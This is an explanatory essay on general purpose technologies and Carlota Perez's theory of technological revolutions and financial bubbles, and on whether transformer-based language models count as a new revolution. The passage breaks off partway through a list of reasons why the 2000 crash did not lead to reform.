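# General purpose technologies, Carlota Perez's technological revolutions, and whether transformers qualify

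## Why economists single out a few technologies

A general purpose technology is one that many industries use as an input, that keeps improving, and that makes its users' own innovation more productive. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992). In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009), Carlota Perez defines a technological revolution as something larger, a cluster of linked technologies, industries and infrastructures that can transform the rest of the economy, and she counts five since 1771.

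Both ideas now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), especially about large language models. A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers). Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then adapt it to tasks such as answering questions or writing software.

Economists care which inventions matter because sustained growth is recent. Incomes in England and Sweden barely rose between the early fourteenth century and the start of the eighteenth, despite heavy ploughs, windmills and eventually the printing press. Over the past two hundred years, income per head in Britain and Sweden has grown by around 1.5 percent a year, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), which is enough to multiply income almost twentyfold. Inventions alone are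 therefore not enough to make an economy grow, and it's reasonable to ask whether some contribute far more to growth than others.

### Productivity, diffusion and externalities

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs together, including machines and buildings as well as hours. *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, illustrates both with imaginary firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same mile with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so when it is counted as an input, Alice and Bob have the same total factor productivity. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator, but they dig a mile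 and a half a day. His total factor productivity is 50 percent higher than Bob's, and it is hard to say exactly why. He may have better managers, a better schedule, or drivers who know the machine.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users. Electric motors, for example, supplied less than 5 percent of installed horsepower in the United States around 1900 and more than 80 percent by 1930, according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg.

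An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In Perez's example, once a household has electricity for lighting and refrigeration, radios and vacuum cleaners become easier to sell, though their makers did not pay for the wiring.

### One number for all of technology

Total factor productivity came into growth economics as a leftover. In 1956 Moses Abramovitz compared the American economy of the 1870s with that of about 1950 and concluded that extra resources per head did not explain the rise in output per worker. He suspected growth in the stock of knowledge, a cause so poorly understood that he called the leftover a measure of ignorance. Robert Solow's growth model, from the same year, gave it a symbol. In its simplest form:

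Y = A × F(K, L)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, F is the rule that turns inputs into output, and A is the level of technology. In growth rates, with α for the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, the equation becomes:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and capital takes a third of income. Capital then accounts for one point of the growth and labour for two thirds of a point. Economists attribute the remaining 1.3 points or so, called the residual, to growth in A. Solow recognised that economic forces might drive technical change, according to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, but his model took the growth rate of A as given.

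A is a single number for everything people know how to do, so a 1 percent rise could come from a new kind of engine, ten thousand small improvements to locks and ledgers, or Carlos's scheduling. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg started from this problem. They complained that economists' models had no way to distinguish the microprocessor from "yet another electronic gadget". Economic historians such as David Landes and Nathan Rosenberg routinely made that distinction, and gave steam, electricity and semiconductors a special role in growth.

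Rosenberg's account of the electric motor supports the historians' case. Steam-powered factories transmitted power through belts and shafts, so managers had to group work near the engine according to how much power each job needed. Electric motors let them put machines wherever the work required. Cheaper energy accounted for part of the gain, and much of the rest came from redesigning factories around the motor. In aggregate figures, the gain from redesign is included in the residual and isn't linked to electricity. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wanted more than such anecdotes. They asked what characteristics of the steam engine, the electric motor or the silicon wafer could let a handful of technologies raise the growth of whole economies for decades.

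### From Kondratiev to Perez

An older tradition approached the same question through the history of booms and slumps. It goes back to a dispute over the crisis of 1920–21, which many Bolsheviks thought exceptional. The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev disagreed, arguing that capitalism had already completed two long cycles of about fifty years each since 1789. Day's *The Theory of Long Waves* gives his dates as expansion until 1809, relative stagnation until 1849, expansion again until 1873, and then another decline. On this view, the crisis was part of how capitalism regains its balance, not a sign that it was about to collapse. However, the first cycle lasted sixty years rather than fifty, and two cycles are weak evidence for a law.

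Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who brought the name "Kondratieff cycles" into the literature, attributed the cycles to successive technological revolutions. This fitted his wider view of capitalism. In *Creative Destruction*, Schumpeter (1950) described it as a system that rebuilds its own structure, "incessantly destroying the old one, incessantly creating a new one". He thought a village shopkeeper had more to fear from the department store and the mail-order house than from another shop like his own, because competitors who sell the same thing a little cheaper seldom threaten an established firm. He also thought it pointless to judge such a process at a single moment, because its effects take decades to appear.

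Schumpeter's idea of technological revolutions has held up better than his account of the business cycles they cause. Christopher Freeman, a British economist at the University of Sussex and a sympathetic critic, argued in *A Schumpeterian Renaissance?* (2003) that Schumpeter treated the revolutions and the cycles as simultaneous, when the cycles must come later. Others doubted that such long cycles, or long waves, exist. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, wrote that there was still no general consensus that they do.

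Freeman and the "neo-Schumpeterians" around him studied how firms innovate, why innovations cluster, and how they spread. Economists had studied little of this before. Freeman recalls that when Everett Rogers surveyed the field for a 1962 book on diffusion, he could find only one study of the diffusion of industrial innovations in the economics literature.

Perez and Freeman published a joint article on the subject in 1988. She later broke with the idea of long waves because of the 1920s. Schumpeter's dating put that decade in a downswing, but the United States had high growth and a financial boom, and most of the technologies behind the prosperity after 1945 were already spreading. In *From long waves to great surges*, Perez (2015) describes how she set GDP figures aside and instead followed the spread of each group of technologies. She called the resulting pattern a great surge of development.

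The change lets Perez avoid the statistical argument over fifty-year cycles, but it makes her account harder to test. Economists can check a long wave against output figures, whereas Perez describes a great surge as a historical narrative, which depends a good deal on the historian's judgement about which technologies belong together and when their surge began.

### Growth theory in the 1990s

The other tradition developed among economists who build mathematical models. Solow had taken technical progress as given, but from the mid-1980s many economists followed Paul Romer in trying to explain it within their models. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a mathematical model of creative destruction, for which they shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with the historian Joel Mokyr. In their model, the firm with the best product earns monopoly profits until a rival makes a better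 one. Firms spend more on research when they expect to stay ahead for longer, but more research by all firms shortens every lead. The balance between these two effects sets the rate of growth.

Important externalities can lead the market to do too little research or too much. The makers of a better product build on what they learned from the one it displaces, so an innovation is worth more to society than to the firm that paid for it. This is a reason to subsidise research. But the new firm also takes over the old firm's profits and may earn a great deal from a very slight improvement, in which case the market does too much research. According to the Nobel Prize account, which effect is larger varies between markets and over time.

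Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's working paper came out in the same year (a journal published it in 1995). They objected that the economy in many of the newer growth models was "flat". Innovation went on with much the same intensity everywhere, so it could not matter where a breakthrough happened. They put one technology upstream of many industries and studied the interactions between its makers and its users. They acknowledged that they had modelled only that relationship, not the whole economy, so their conclusions about aggregate growth were inferences. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) then modelled an entire economy whose growth comes from a succession of general purpose technologies. A sequel, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, dealt with adoption by one sector after another.

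The two traditions are close despite their different methods. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected each era's leading technology to run into diminishing returns and give way to another, and thought this succession might produce long technological waves "in Schumpeter's spirit". Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, connect the general purpose technology with earlier work by Freeman and Perez on constellations of key technologies. The main difference is that growth theorists look for one technology with unusual properties, whereas Perez looks for a constellation and treats no single technology in it as sufficient.

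### The same initials, and two separate questions

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg shortened "general purpose technology" to "GPT". In product names such as GPT-4, the letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer". The model is generative because it produces text, and pre-trained because its developers train it on a broad body of text before they adapt it. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design that most large language models use. The shared abbreviation is a coincidence, and a product's name is not evidence of its economic importance.

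*GPTs are GPTs* (2023) is more cautious than its title, which states that generative pre-trained transformers are general purpose technologies. The study estimates which work tasks language models could affect, and finds such tasks across a diverse range of American occupations. This is evidence about how widely people might use the models, which the study treats as the easiest criterion to examine at so early a stage. It does not consider total factor productivity.

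A second confusion, between general purpose technologies and industrial revolutions, is more harmful because it is built into the way people talk about those revolutions. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. It pairs each past industrial revolution with a general purpose technology: steam with the first, electricity with the second, and information and communications technology with the third. Kishtainy argues that AI is probably another such technology, so we may well be living through a fourth revolution. Under this scheme, deciding whether AI is a general purpose technology nearly settles whether a revolution is under way.

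Perez rejects that step. "A revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution", wrote Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, and electricity is one of her examples. For Bresnahan and Trajtenberg the electric motor is a model case of a general purpose technology. For Perez electricity was one branch of a revolution in steel and heavy engineering, since neither electrical equipment nor long-distance cables would have been possible without cheap steel. She places AI in the same way, inside the information and communications revolution that began with the microprocessor in 1971. (Even the numbering differs. Kishtainy's fourth revolution would be the sixth on Perez's list.)

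Electricity and AI can therefore each qualify as a general purpose technology without qualifying as a technological revolution. To judge whether AI is a general purpose technology, economists can look at how widely people use it, how fast it improves, and whether its users innovate more because of it. To call it a technological revolution, they would have to show that it is at the centre of a new set of connected industries and infrastructure, and is more than the latest product of earlier chips and networks.

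## What Perez means by a technological revolution

Perez starts with a single new product, shows how products group into systems, and defines a technological revolution as a group of such systems.

### From one product to a system of systems

In *Technological revolutions, paradigm shifts and socio-institutional change*, Perez separates invention from innovation, as Schumpeter did. An invention can stay in the laboratory forever. It becomes an innovation when somebody first sells it, and it changes society only if many people adopt it. Most innovations are incremental, which means they improve something that already exists. A radical innovation is a new departure, such as nylon, which could not have come from a long series of improvements to rayon plants.

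Progress after a radical innovation usually follows an S-shaped curve. The first version is crude, and makers and customers take time to learn what it is good for. Once the market settles on a dominant design, improvements come quickly, then slow as the technology matures. Engineers also come to share an idea of what counts as better. They expect each microprocessor to be smaller, faster and cheaper than the last. Perez notes that in the 1950s and 1960s they expected cars and aeroplanes to keep getting bigger.

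Technologies develop in groups, which Perez and Freeman call technology systems. If they developed separately, the rise of some would offset the decline of others and there would be no revolutions. Television needed factories for sets and for broadcasting equipment, and it changed film, music and advertising. A long series of household electrical appliances began with the refrigerator and the washing machine and petered out with the electric carving knife. The carving knife was new, but it was a very small step for households already used to electrical appliances.

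Later products in a system therefore spread faster, though they have less room to grow. Air conditioning took 24 years from 1954 to reach 90 percent of American-made cars. Radial tyres, which arrived in 1970, took less than eight years.

The same head start puts products that don't fit the established systems at a disadvantage. Early transistors went into portable radios, and the integrated chips of the early 1960s went mainly into hearing aids. Engineers had already thought of putting chips into computers, but the market for that did not yet exist. This is a large part of Perez's explanation of why change comes in bursts. Established systems favour products that suit them and shut out the rest, until opportunities within those systems run low and investors start to look elsewhere.

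Perez places a technological revolution one level higher still, as "a cluster of clusters or a system of systems". In the information and communications technology (ICT) revolution, the first system formed around microprocessors and their early uses in calculators, games and control instruments. Minicomputers, personal computers, software, telecommunications and the Internet followed, each starting its own system and enlarging the market for the others.

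### Two defining features

A revolution differs from a random collection of systems because its systems depend strongly on one another, technically and as markets, and because together they can transform the rest of the economy.

Interdependence can take several forms. The new industries may draw on the same science, need the same new skills, or share suppliers and distributors. They are often each other's main customers, so growth in computers brings growth in semiconductors, and vice versa. Buyers who have learned to use one product also find the next one easier to use.

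The second feature, the effect on the rest of the economy, is what makes a group of new industries a revolution. The group could be large, closely connected and very profitable, and still leave farming, banking and government much as they were. Perez's best example of the wider effect is the car industry after 1970. Many experts thought it had matured, and that its future lay in a standardised "world car" with engines from one country and gearboxes from another. Instead, a Japanese way of organising production, together with information technology, renewed it. The ICT revolution had changed how an older industry designed, made and sold its product.

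Both features are matters of degree, and Perez sets no threshold for either. Two historians who agree on every fact about the railways could still disagree about whether the railways transformed enough of the economy to count as a separate revolution.

### The branches and the key input

Perez sorts the industries in a revolution by role. Motive branches produce its cheap input, which in the ICT revolution means semiconductors. Carrier branches, such as computers, software and mobile phones, are the most visible users of that input, and their products show people what it can do. Infrastructures, such as the Internet, extend the market for every industry. Induced branches may be old and technically unremarkable, but the new industries can't spread fully without them. For example, online shopping depends on parcel delivery, so courier firms have grown very quickly and reorganised around it.

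A technology can move from one of these roles to another. Electrical equipment was one of the new industries of the third revolution, and universal electricity was an infrastructure of the fourth. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017), an essay on the website The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions, Perez also lists electricity among the fourth revolution's low-cost inputs. Assigning a technology more than one role is reasonable as history, but it gives the historian a lot of freedom to make a technology fit the scheme.

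The key input is under tighter control. Perez sets four conditions on it:

1. It is obviously cheap and getting cheaper.
2. It is inexhaustible for the foreseeable future.
3. It has applications everywhere.
4. It can raise the power and lower the cost of capital and labour.

Perez emphasizes cost because a new technology enters an economy that suits the old one, and its spread depends on millions of separate decisions by managers and engineers. A comparison of costs is enough to persuade them, even if they don't believe in a revolution. The finished products can be expensive at first, as computers were, as long as their core input is cheap. Wider use then raises demand for the input, larger output lowers its cost, and the lower cost opens up more uses.

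The second condition concerns expectations about supply. Oil was always finite, but firms would hardly have redesigned their factories around it if they had expected it to run short in five years. The fourth condition rules out goods that are only cheap and common. Salt has many uses, but a bigger supply of it does not let a worker or a machine produce much more, whereas oil in a tractor lets one farm worker cultivate far more land.

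Historians can check this part of the definition more easily than the others because they can track prices. According to Perez, Freeman did so for coal, steel, oil and microchips and found the falling prices that the theory requires. The first revolution is a weaker case because its key input, water power, fits poorly with the third condition. Factories that used it had to be near water, and Perez herself credits the steam engine with freeing industry from that need.

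### The techno-economic paradigm

A technological revolution also changes industries that make none of its products. Perez explains this with the techno-economic paradigm, the shared idea of best practice that forms as people learn to use the new technologies. Cheap steel or chips alone cannot explain the change. The paradigm has three parts.

The first is the structure of costs. A new input and a new infrastructure change relative costs, and therefore which investments look sensible. Perez observes that Wedgwood pottery could not travel far by mule without breaking, but rivers and canals could carry it to the sea, and from there it could reach the rest of the world. Cheaper transport cuts a firm's costs directly. It also brings more customers within reach, so the firm can produce on a larger scale at a lower cost per item.

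The second part is people's sense of where the opportunities are. Some lie in improving the new technologies and others in applying them to older industries. Petrochemical firms learned to rearrange molecules, and went from plastics to textile fibres, fertilisers, detergents and medicines. After a few such successes, investors knew where to look for the next one. Before then, even a pioneer could miss an opportunity. Werner Siemens, who built one of the great electrical companies, thought that wiring every home was utopian.

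The third part is organisation. The penny post, the telegraph and the railways together turned British banks from isolated local businesses into national branch networks. A century later, managers in the age of mass production favoured tall hierarchies, narrowly defined jobs and large stocks of finished goods, and believed every task had one best method. The ICT revolution brought a preference for flatter networks, staff with several skills, and production that follows demand closely. Perez estimates that public bodies tend to adopt such changes twenty or thirty years after firms do, since no competitor is threatening to put them out of business.

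In time these practices become common sense. Schools, regulators, suppliers and customers adapt to them, which helps any innovation that fits them and hinders the technologies of the next revolution.

The paradigm is the most ambitious part of the theory and the hardest to test, because common sense can't be measured the way the price of steel can. Some of the principles Perez lists are also so broad that they would be difficult to contradict. For the third revolution, for example, she includes both great scale, for firms that seek power in world markets, and the success of small firms, if they are local.

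### The five revolutions

Each revolution begins with what Perez calls a big bang, an innovation so impressive that entrepreneurs notice a new field of profits. The table follows Perez but shortens her longer lists.

| Revolution | Initiating event | Key input | Infrastructure | Paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution, from 1771 | Arkwright's mill opens in Cromford, England | Water power | Canals, turnpike roads | Factories, mechanisation, timekeeping, local networks |
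| Steam and railways, from 1829 | Trial of the *Rocket* steam engine for the Liverpool–Manchester railway | Coal | Railways, telegraph, universal post, large ports | Industrial cities, national markets, standard parts |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering, from 1875 | Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Steel | Steamship routes, transcontinental railways, worldwide telegraph, electrical networks | Giant structures, vertical integration, applied science, cost accounting |
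| Oil, the automobile and mass production, from 1908 | First Model T leaves the Ford plant in Detroit | Oil | Roads, airports, oil pipelines, universal electricity | Mass markets, standard products, hierarchies, suburbs |
| ICT, from 1971 | Intel announces its microprocessor in Santa Clara, California | Microchips | Digital telecommunications, Internet | Networks, use of information, niche markets, globalisation |

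Perez calls the dating of these revolutions "inevitably fuzzy", because each one takes shape while the previous one is still winding down. The gaps between the initiating events are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, so a regular interval is not part of the theory. The events are also of very different kinds. One is a trial run, another is a product announcement, and two are the openings of buildings. Each had important consequences, but historians can judge that importance only in hindsight.

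A revolution can also include old industries, such as coal and iron mining, which became central once railways and steam engines needed their output. The list for a revolution can also grow. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) updates the table, adding artificial intelligence, robotics and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections) to the industries of the fifth revolution, and platforms and "data as raw material" to its paradigm.

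### Mass production, part by part

The fourth revolution illustrates the whole definition. Its radical innovation was a cheap car, the Model T of 1908. Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, and a long series of incremental improvements to products and processes followed.

A technology system grew up around the car. It included parts suppliers, dealers and service stations, and eventually suburbs and shopping centres. Other systems developed alongside it, including one for electrical home appliances, one for petrochemicals, and one that combined oil-powered farm machinery with synthetic fertilisers and pesticides.

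These systems depended on one another enough to satisfy Perez's first feature. Oil refineries supplied fuel for cars and tractors and raw material for plastics and fertilisers. Demand for petrol in turn led refinery engineers to try to get more of it, and less of the heavier products, from each barrel. Suburban families needed cars to get about and bought appliances for their houses.

Oil is a good match for the four conditions on a key input. It was cheap and getting cheaper, and firms could plan on a plentiful supply. They used it for transport, farming, electricity and synthetic materials. Oil-powered tractors and lorries greatly increased what one worker could do.

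In Perez's terms, the oil and plastics industries were the motive branches, and the makers of cars and electrical appliances were the carriers. Roads, pipelines, airports and household electricity formed the infrastructure. The main induced branch was construction. House-building was an old industry, but each new suburban estate enlarged the market for cars and appliances. Builders also needed standardised materials, which became a technology system of their own.

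All three parts of the paradigm changed as well. Cheap oil favoured machines and materials that used a lot of energy. Investors saw opportunities in standard products for mass markets and in anything a suburban household might buy. In organisation, Ford's assembly line spread along with Taylorism, a system of management that broke work into simple, closely specified tasks and left planning to others. The chemical company Du Pont developed a corporate structure of many layers, departments and divisions, and firms in other industries copied it.

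The second defining feature is the transformation of the rest of the economy, including activities unrelated to cars. By the 1960s and 1970s, tour operators were selling identical charter holidays in bulk. Government ministries in the 1960s closely resembled large manufacturing corporations, with operations manuals and hierarchies. Ford had earlier cut his workforce, more than doubled the average wage and promised cars that his own workers could afford. Perez treats this as an early sign of the mass consumption that came later.

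Perez developed her categories by studying this revolution and the others on her list, so the close fit is to be expected and is not independent evidence for the theory. The case does show why she refuses to call any one invention a revolution. The Model T would have been little more than a successful car without cheap petrol, paved roads or suburbs.

### Other ways to divide the same history

Other writers count differently. Perez and Murray Leach, who naturally prefer Perez's scheme, compare it with several rivals.

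The American economist Robert Gordon counts three industrial revolutions, beginning around 1750, 1870 and 1960. He judges them mainly by how much they improved daily life in the United States, and ranks the second, which brought electricity, running water and the car, far above the other two. He considers the information revolution minor by comparison, with little promise for productivity or living standards.

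Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, counts four revolutions. The first starts in 1784 and is based on steam and water power. The second starts in 1870 and includes electricity and mass production, and the third starts in 1969 with electronics and computers. The fourth has no starting date and centres on artificial intelligence, robotics and connected machines, together with biotechnology, nanotechnology and renewable energy. Schwab is mainly interested in how factories work, which is probably why he includes Ford's methods in the second revolution but doesn't mention the car.

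Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, count only two "machine ages". In the first, machines replaced muscle power. In the second, which they say began sometime in the 2010s, machines are replacing mental work.

These writers agree about most of the underlying events. One disagreement is that Gordon and Schwab treat the century after 1870 as a single revolution, while Perez divides it at 1908. The argument for dividing it is that the key input changed from steel to oil, roads replaced railways and steamships as the leading infrastructure, and managers turned from giant plants to mass markets. The argument against is that electricity was important throughout, and that in Perez's own chronology the later part of the third revolution overlaps with the start of the fourth by more than a decade. A historian who cares most about household comforts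 has good reason to treat the century as one revolution.

The other large disagreement is over whether machines that do mental work begin a new era. Schwab, Brynjolfsson and McAfee think they do, while Perez places these machines in a revolution that was already forty years old by the 2010s. Perez and Murray Leach attribute the disagreement with Schwab mainly to definitions. Schwab looks for new technologies that change industry, while Perez looks for a new combination of inputs, infrastructures, products and organisation.

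In the 2017 essay, Perez objects that dividing history into two machine ages hides important swings in growth, employment and inequality. Her objection is fair if we want to learn how governments handled earlier upheavals, but two ages may be enough if we want to know what kind of human effort machines can replace.

### Can evidence decide between them?

According to Perez and Murray Leach, none of these schemes, including Perez's own, can be judged correct or incorrect, because they are theories and each divides history to suit its own question. The two had first hoped to analyse together the historical data behind the rival accounts, but they found that the data were scant and the experts disagreed. Even for the British Industrial Revolution, which economic historians have studied for decades, four groups of scholars had produced conflicting estimates of the sources of growth.

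In 1940 the economist Simon Kuznets reviewed Schumpeter's theory of long cycles. He agreed that innovation drives growth and that industries start slowly, expand rapidly and then level off. But he did not think Schumpeter had established that fifty-year cycles exist or that great innovations cluster in time. Perez has given up fixed cycles, but the objection about clustering still applies to her because she defines a revolution as a cluster of innovations.

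Scholars with similar views have also drawn up different lists. Andrew Tylecote, who borrowed from Perez's early work, begins his revolutions in 1780, 1850, 1896 and 1945. The last three dates fall almost exactly in the middle of revolutions on Perez's list. John Mathews counts the switch to renewable energy as a sixth revolution.

If the data cannot show that there have been five revolutions, then counting five is a way of organising history rather than a finding about it. The same would be true of any claim that a sixth has begun, or that it has not. Any regularities among the five are also less impressive than they seem, because Perez, who found them, also chose the cases and set their flexible dates.

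Perez sometimes writes as if her framework could be tested. She holds that the regularities are strong enough to guide companies and governments. She and Murray Leach criticise academics who declare with certainty, without citing data, that a fourth industrial revolution is under way. Yet in the same paper they place the spring of 2022 at the turning point of the fifth technological revolution, the crisis between a revolution's speculative first half and its broader second half. It is hard to see how a framework that cannot be wrong could support such a definite claim.

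Several parts of Perez's scheme can be tested, even if the scheme as a whole may not be, so "cannot be judged correct or not" is too strong. Economists can check whether the price of a proposed key input has fallen for decades, how many industries buy it, and whether the new industries are one another's customers. Business historians can trace whether a way of organising work has spread beyond the firms that invented it. Perez allows for such tests when she proposes that historians first identify a revolution roughly and then look for evidence to "strengthen or question" the expected pattern. A technology whose main input stayed expensive, or whose methods never spread beyond its own industry, would not meet her definition.

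## How a revolution spreads: installation, turning point and deployment

Perez argues that each revolution spreads in two periods, installation and deployment, which each last about twenty to thirty years. During installation, investors put large sums into the new technologies, older industries shrink or modernise, and a speculative boom builds up. The boom then collapses into a recession, which she calls the turning point. If governments curb speculation and widen the market for what the new industries can make, deployment begins, and the benefits can reach far more people.

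Perez explains this pattern largely by the behaviour of investors. Schumpeter defined capitalism as a system in which innovators work with borrowed money, but he wrote much more about the innovators than the lenders. *Finance and technical change* (Perez, 2004) gives lenders an equal role.

### Two kinds of capital

Perez uses "production capital" to mean the owners and managers who make goods and services. Their money is tied up in factories, trained staff, suppliers and customers, so they usually plan for the long term and find it hard to leave an industry that has stopped growing. "Financial capital" means the banks, funds and private investors who move money to wherever they expect the best short-term return. A shareholder can sell canal shares and buy railway shares in an afternoon, but the canal company can't switch to running a railway that quickly.

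Financiers can get stuck in their ways too. In 1878 the American banker J. P. Morgan backed Thomas Edison when the electrical industry was just beginning. Later, at the height of his power, he turned Henry Ford away because he thought cars were toys for the rich. So the argument requires only that some people have money to spare and little stake in the old industries, not that bankers in general can see the future.

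### From idle money to a crash

Perez's 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, splits installation into two phases, irruption and frenzy, and deployment into synergy and maturity.

The process starts while the previous revolution is running out of room to grow. By the early 1970s, for example, makers of mass-produced goods had saturated many of their markets and were struggling to raise productivity. Such firms still make profits but have fewer good uses for them, so money builds up in the hands of investors. Some of it goes abroad, as when British lenders financed canals in American states in the 1820s and 1830s, and when rich countries lent to the Third World in the 1960s and 1970s. Both waves of lending led to debt crises. Some of the money goes to entrepreneurs whom investors would have ignored a few years earlier.

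During irruption, nobody knows which of the new products will sell. Friends, relatives and venture capitalists (investors who buy stakes in risky young firms) pay for a lot of trial and error, while established firms mostly hold back. In the 1970s, according to Perez's essay *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, managers of established firms preferred to buy other companies or move factories to cheaper countries, because making full use of computers would have meant giving up the hierarchies in which they had succeeded. The new firms grow very fast but are still too small to have much effect on national statistics.

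Frenzy begins when a few formulas have worked so well that investors stop looking closely. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, traces their mistake to a well-founded confidence that engineers, after decades of experiment, can build what they promise. A canal company could be confident of joining two rivers without knowing how many boat owners would pay to use the canal.

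Investors then supply more money than good projects can use. They buy shares to resell rather than for the dividends, and share prices stop tracking earnings. Between 1997 and 2000 an index of American technology shares rose by 300 percent, while the whole market, technology included, rose by a little over 60 percent. On the NASDAQ, the exchange that specialised in new technology companies, average prices passed two hundred times earnings. Yet corporate profits outside finance had been roughly flat since 1996. Anyone who pays such prices relies on a later buyer to pay even more, and eventually there are no more buyers.

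Perez thinks these manias have a useful side effect. A railway or telephone network is expensive to build and may not pay off until it covers most of a country. That might put off long-term investors, but it doesn't matter to speculators who plan to sell their shares within months. Speculators therefore pay for more infrastructure than the economy can yet use, and later firms benefit from it. She leaves open whether there is a less painful way to fund it.

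### The turning point and after

The recession exposes fraud and inequality that people tolerated while prices were rising. Politicians come under pressure to regulate finance and to expand markets through public spending or a fairer distribution of income. In a passage quoted in the technology newsletter Stratechery, Perez adds that many of the social reforms appeared gradually during installation and that the crisis brings them together.

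Perez calls the good years of deployment a golden age. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she says that before each earlier golden age, governments gave investment a clear direction, restrained monopolies and finance, and spent on welfare, education and infrastructure.

In the synergy phase, production capital takes the lead. The firms that survived the crash are now large, and banks support them again. In the United States, private investment in buildings and equipment was 80 percent larger than the flow of money through credit markets in 1947 and still about 40 percent larger in 1969. In the 2000s, credit flows rose far above investment. Most of the new jobs are outside the new industries. After 1945, Americans found them mainly in trade, government and services, as suburban households bought things that earlier households had not needed.

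Income inequality moved as Perez would expect. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) shows that the richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income just before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, but only about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. But the figures start in 1917, so they cover only one complete swing from high inequality to low and back.

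Maturity comes when the new markets fill up too. Profits then exceed the opportunities to invest them, so money again becomes available for other uses.

### The dated record

The table follows Perez, with later dates from Perez and Murray Leach where the two differ.

| Surge, from | Boom | Crisis | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Canal mania in Britain | 1793–97, later redated to 1797–1801 | "Great British leap" of the early nineteenth century |
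| 1829 | Railway mania in Britain | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | London-funded railways, ports and telegraphs in Argentina, Australia and the United States | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the United States |
| 1908 | Roaring twenties in the United States | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | Post-war boom |
| 1971 | Internet mania, then a boom in finance and housing | 2000–03, and from 2007–08 | None so far |

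These dates are less firm than they look in a table. The date given for the first crisis changed by four years between 2012 and 2022. In the interview with Lebdioui, Perez dates the Belle Époque from 1871 to 1914, which would put the start of this golden age four years before the revolution that is supposed to have caused it. She was probably using the conventional dates, since elsewhere she says it began after the crisis of the 1890s.

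The crises also vary greatly in length, which Perez attributes to politics. She suggests that the American crisis lasted until 1943 partly because of resistance to the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of public works and reform, and that only wartime cooperation between government and industry made a welfare state acceptable.

### The British railway mania

The railways of the 1840s are probably the clearest case of installation. The *Rocket* had proved itself in 1829, and engineers had since improved both track and engines. By the 1840s, a line between any two cities looked like a sure profit.

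British railway investment peaked in 1847 at 7 percent of national income, according to estimates that Perez cites. It made up nearly 55 percent of gross fixed capital formation, the country's total spending on buildings, machinery and other lasting equipment. A modern equivalent is hard to find. At the top of the internet boom, venture capital amounted to about 1 percent of American GDP, though that leaves out what telephone companies and other large firms spent on the same technologies.

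Speculation took over from ordinary investment, as Perez describes. Some railway companies that had made no profit paid dividends with money from new shareholders. This kept existing shareholders happy and attracted more. The payments could continue only while new money came in, and the boom collapsed in 1847.

A recession followed from 1848 to 1850. Stronger companies bought weaker ones, often because a failed line could still fill a gap in a larger network. The Victorian boom came next. The Great Exhibition of 1851 displayed British machinery to the world, and trade unions began to replace the workers' revolts of the previous decade. Perez and Murray Leach quote an 1857 letter in which Friedrich Engels warned Karl Marx not to expect a rising, because long prosperity had made the masses "damn lethargic".

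The evidence for the mania is strong. Perez shows how it took off by charting the miles of railway that Parliament authorised each year. This is a good measure of enthusiasm, but it doesn't show how much track was built, and her argument depends on the mania having left behind a usable network. The investment figures are more helpful here because they record what companies spent on actual works.

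The turning point is harder to see here, because two years is very little time to rebuild a country's institutions. Someone who knew only this case might conclude that the economy recovered by itself.

### Two crashes and no golden age

The ICT revolution is hard to fit to this sequence. In 2004 Perez listed the 1990s bubble alongside canal mania, railway mania and the 1920s as examples of the frenzy that ends an installation period. The NASDAQ had collapsed in 2000, so the turning point should have been under way. Instead, another boom followed, in housing and finance, and then a much bigger crash in 2008.

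Perez answered in 2009 that the two bubbles were two stages of a single event, together equivalent to 1929. In the 1920s people had speculated on cars, radio and electricity and on new financial products at the same time. This time they speculated on technology first and then on finance.

Perez shows how different the stages were. In the late 1990s, real interest rates (rates after allowing for inflation) were between 6 and 7 percent, but people still borrowed because they expected so much from the Internet. She calls this "opportunity pull". In the 2000s, real rates were the lowest since the 1970s, and investors with cheap money looked for something to buy, which she calls "easy credit push". Information technology accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the companies that went public during the internet boom and about 20 percent during the later one, while the share of financial companies rose.

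Why did the first crash not lead to reform? Perez gives several reasons:

- The losses were mostly confined to the NASDAQ, and the recession was mild. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply, and more money flowed into the economy after the attacks of September 2001.
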